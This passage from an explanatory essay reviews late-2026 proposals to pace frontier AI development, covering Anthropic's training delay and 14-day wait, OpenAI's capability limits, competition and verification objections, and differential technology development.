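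On 12 September, Amodei called for a general slowdown. His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors. He had seen little point in the pause that some researchers proposed in 2023, because they could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits, and that they then seek agreements with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed on the need to pace progress.

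On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that when a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, limits how fast AI can improve itself, and controls the pace of progress at the frontier. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

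OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. UA.News' Chinese-language analysis, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, explains that a company would have to demonstrate suitable safeguards before moving to the next level of capability, and could raise the limit as safety methods improved. But OpenAI does not specify what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

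### Objections to slowing down, and to slowing too little

Huang wants companies to develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. He regards the incidents as the growing pains of young companies. He has a financial interest in speed because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on. But AI companies may also profit from caution. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* quotes the software executive Maya Mikhailov, who says that training new models costs billions and that most business customers don't use the best ones already on sale. New rules could also burden cheaper rivals. These motives justify examining the proposals carefully, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary.

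A more serious objection is that a company or country that slows down alone may let others overtake it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Chinese companies kept going at full speed, a six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of such a lead. The American companies could absorb one such delay, but not one every few months. Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement with it.

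American companies may also each be willing to slow down only if the others do. An agreement between them could solve this, but competition law might treat it as a cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the conflict with competition law.

Others think the measures are too weak. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay, because only the company knew the original date and will decide when it is ready. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before it sold shares to the public. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports independent evaluators but reports that companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect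 trade secrets. He also doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to get around them.

These criticisms are largely right that little can be verified. But UA.News reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security. If the report is accurate, the move sacrifices some progress on capabilities, though UA.News adds that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up some of the lost time.

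### Protective technologies first

Slowing all technological development delays cures as well as dangers. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones instead. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) distinguishes between making a risky technology safer, building defences against it and replacing it with something less risky. For AI and biology, such measures could include better ways to inspect a model's reasoning, software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws, and vaccines that factories can produce quickly against a new disease.

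Anthropic's 14-day wait puts defence first on a small scale, because safety and security researchers can use the new model during those two weeks. If a company trained such a model every four months, the researchers' head start would cover about 12 per cent of the time between models. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would raise that share to between half and three-quarters. Huang also wants faster development of monitoring and containment, and Nvidia is giving British researchers $250 million worth of support over five years. But his conclusion that all AI should go faster doesn't follow, because speeding up attack and defence equally would not put defence first.

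The main difficulty is telling which research is protective. Researchers developed a method of training AI on human judgements partly to make it safer, but it later also helped turn language models into popular products. A tool that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, so companies would have to give it to defenders early, and defenders would have to repair their systems quickly. Physical defences are easier to recognise but slower to build. AI may be able to design a vaccine in days, but doctors still need to test it and factories need to make it, so governments would have to pay for much of the testing and manufacturing capacity before they knew which disease it was for.
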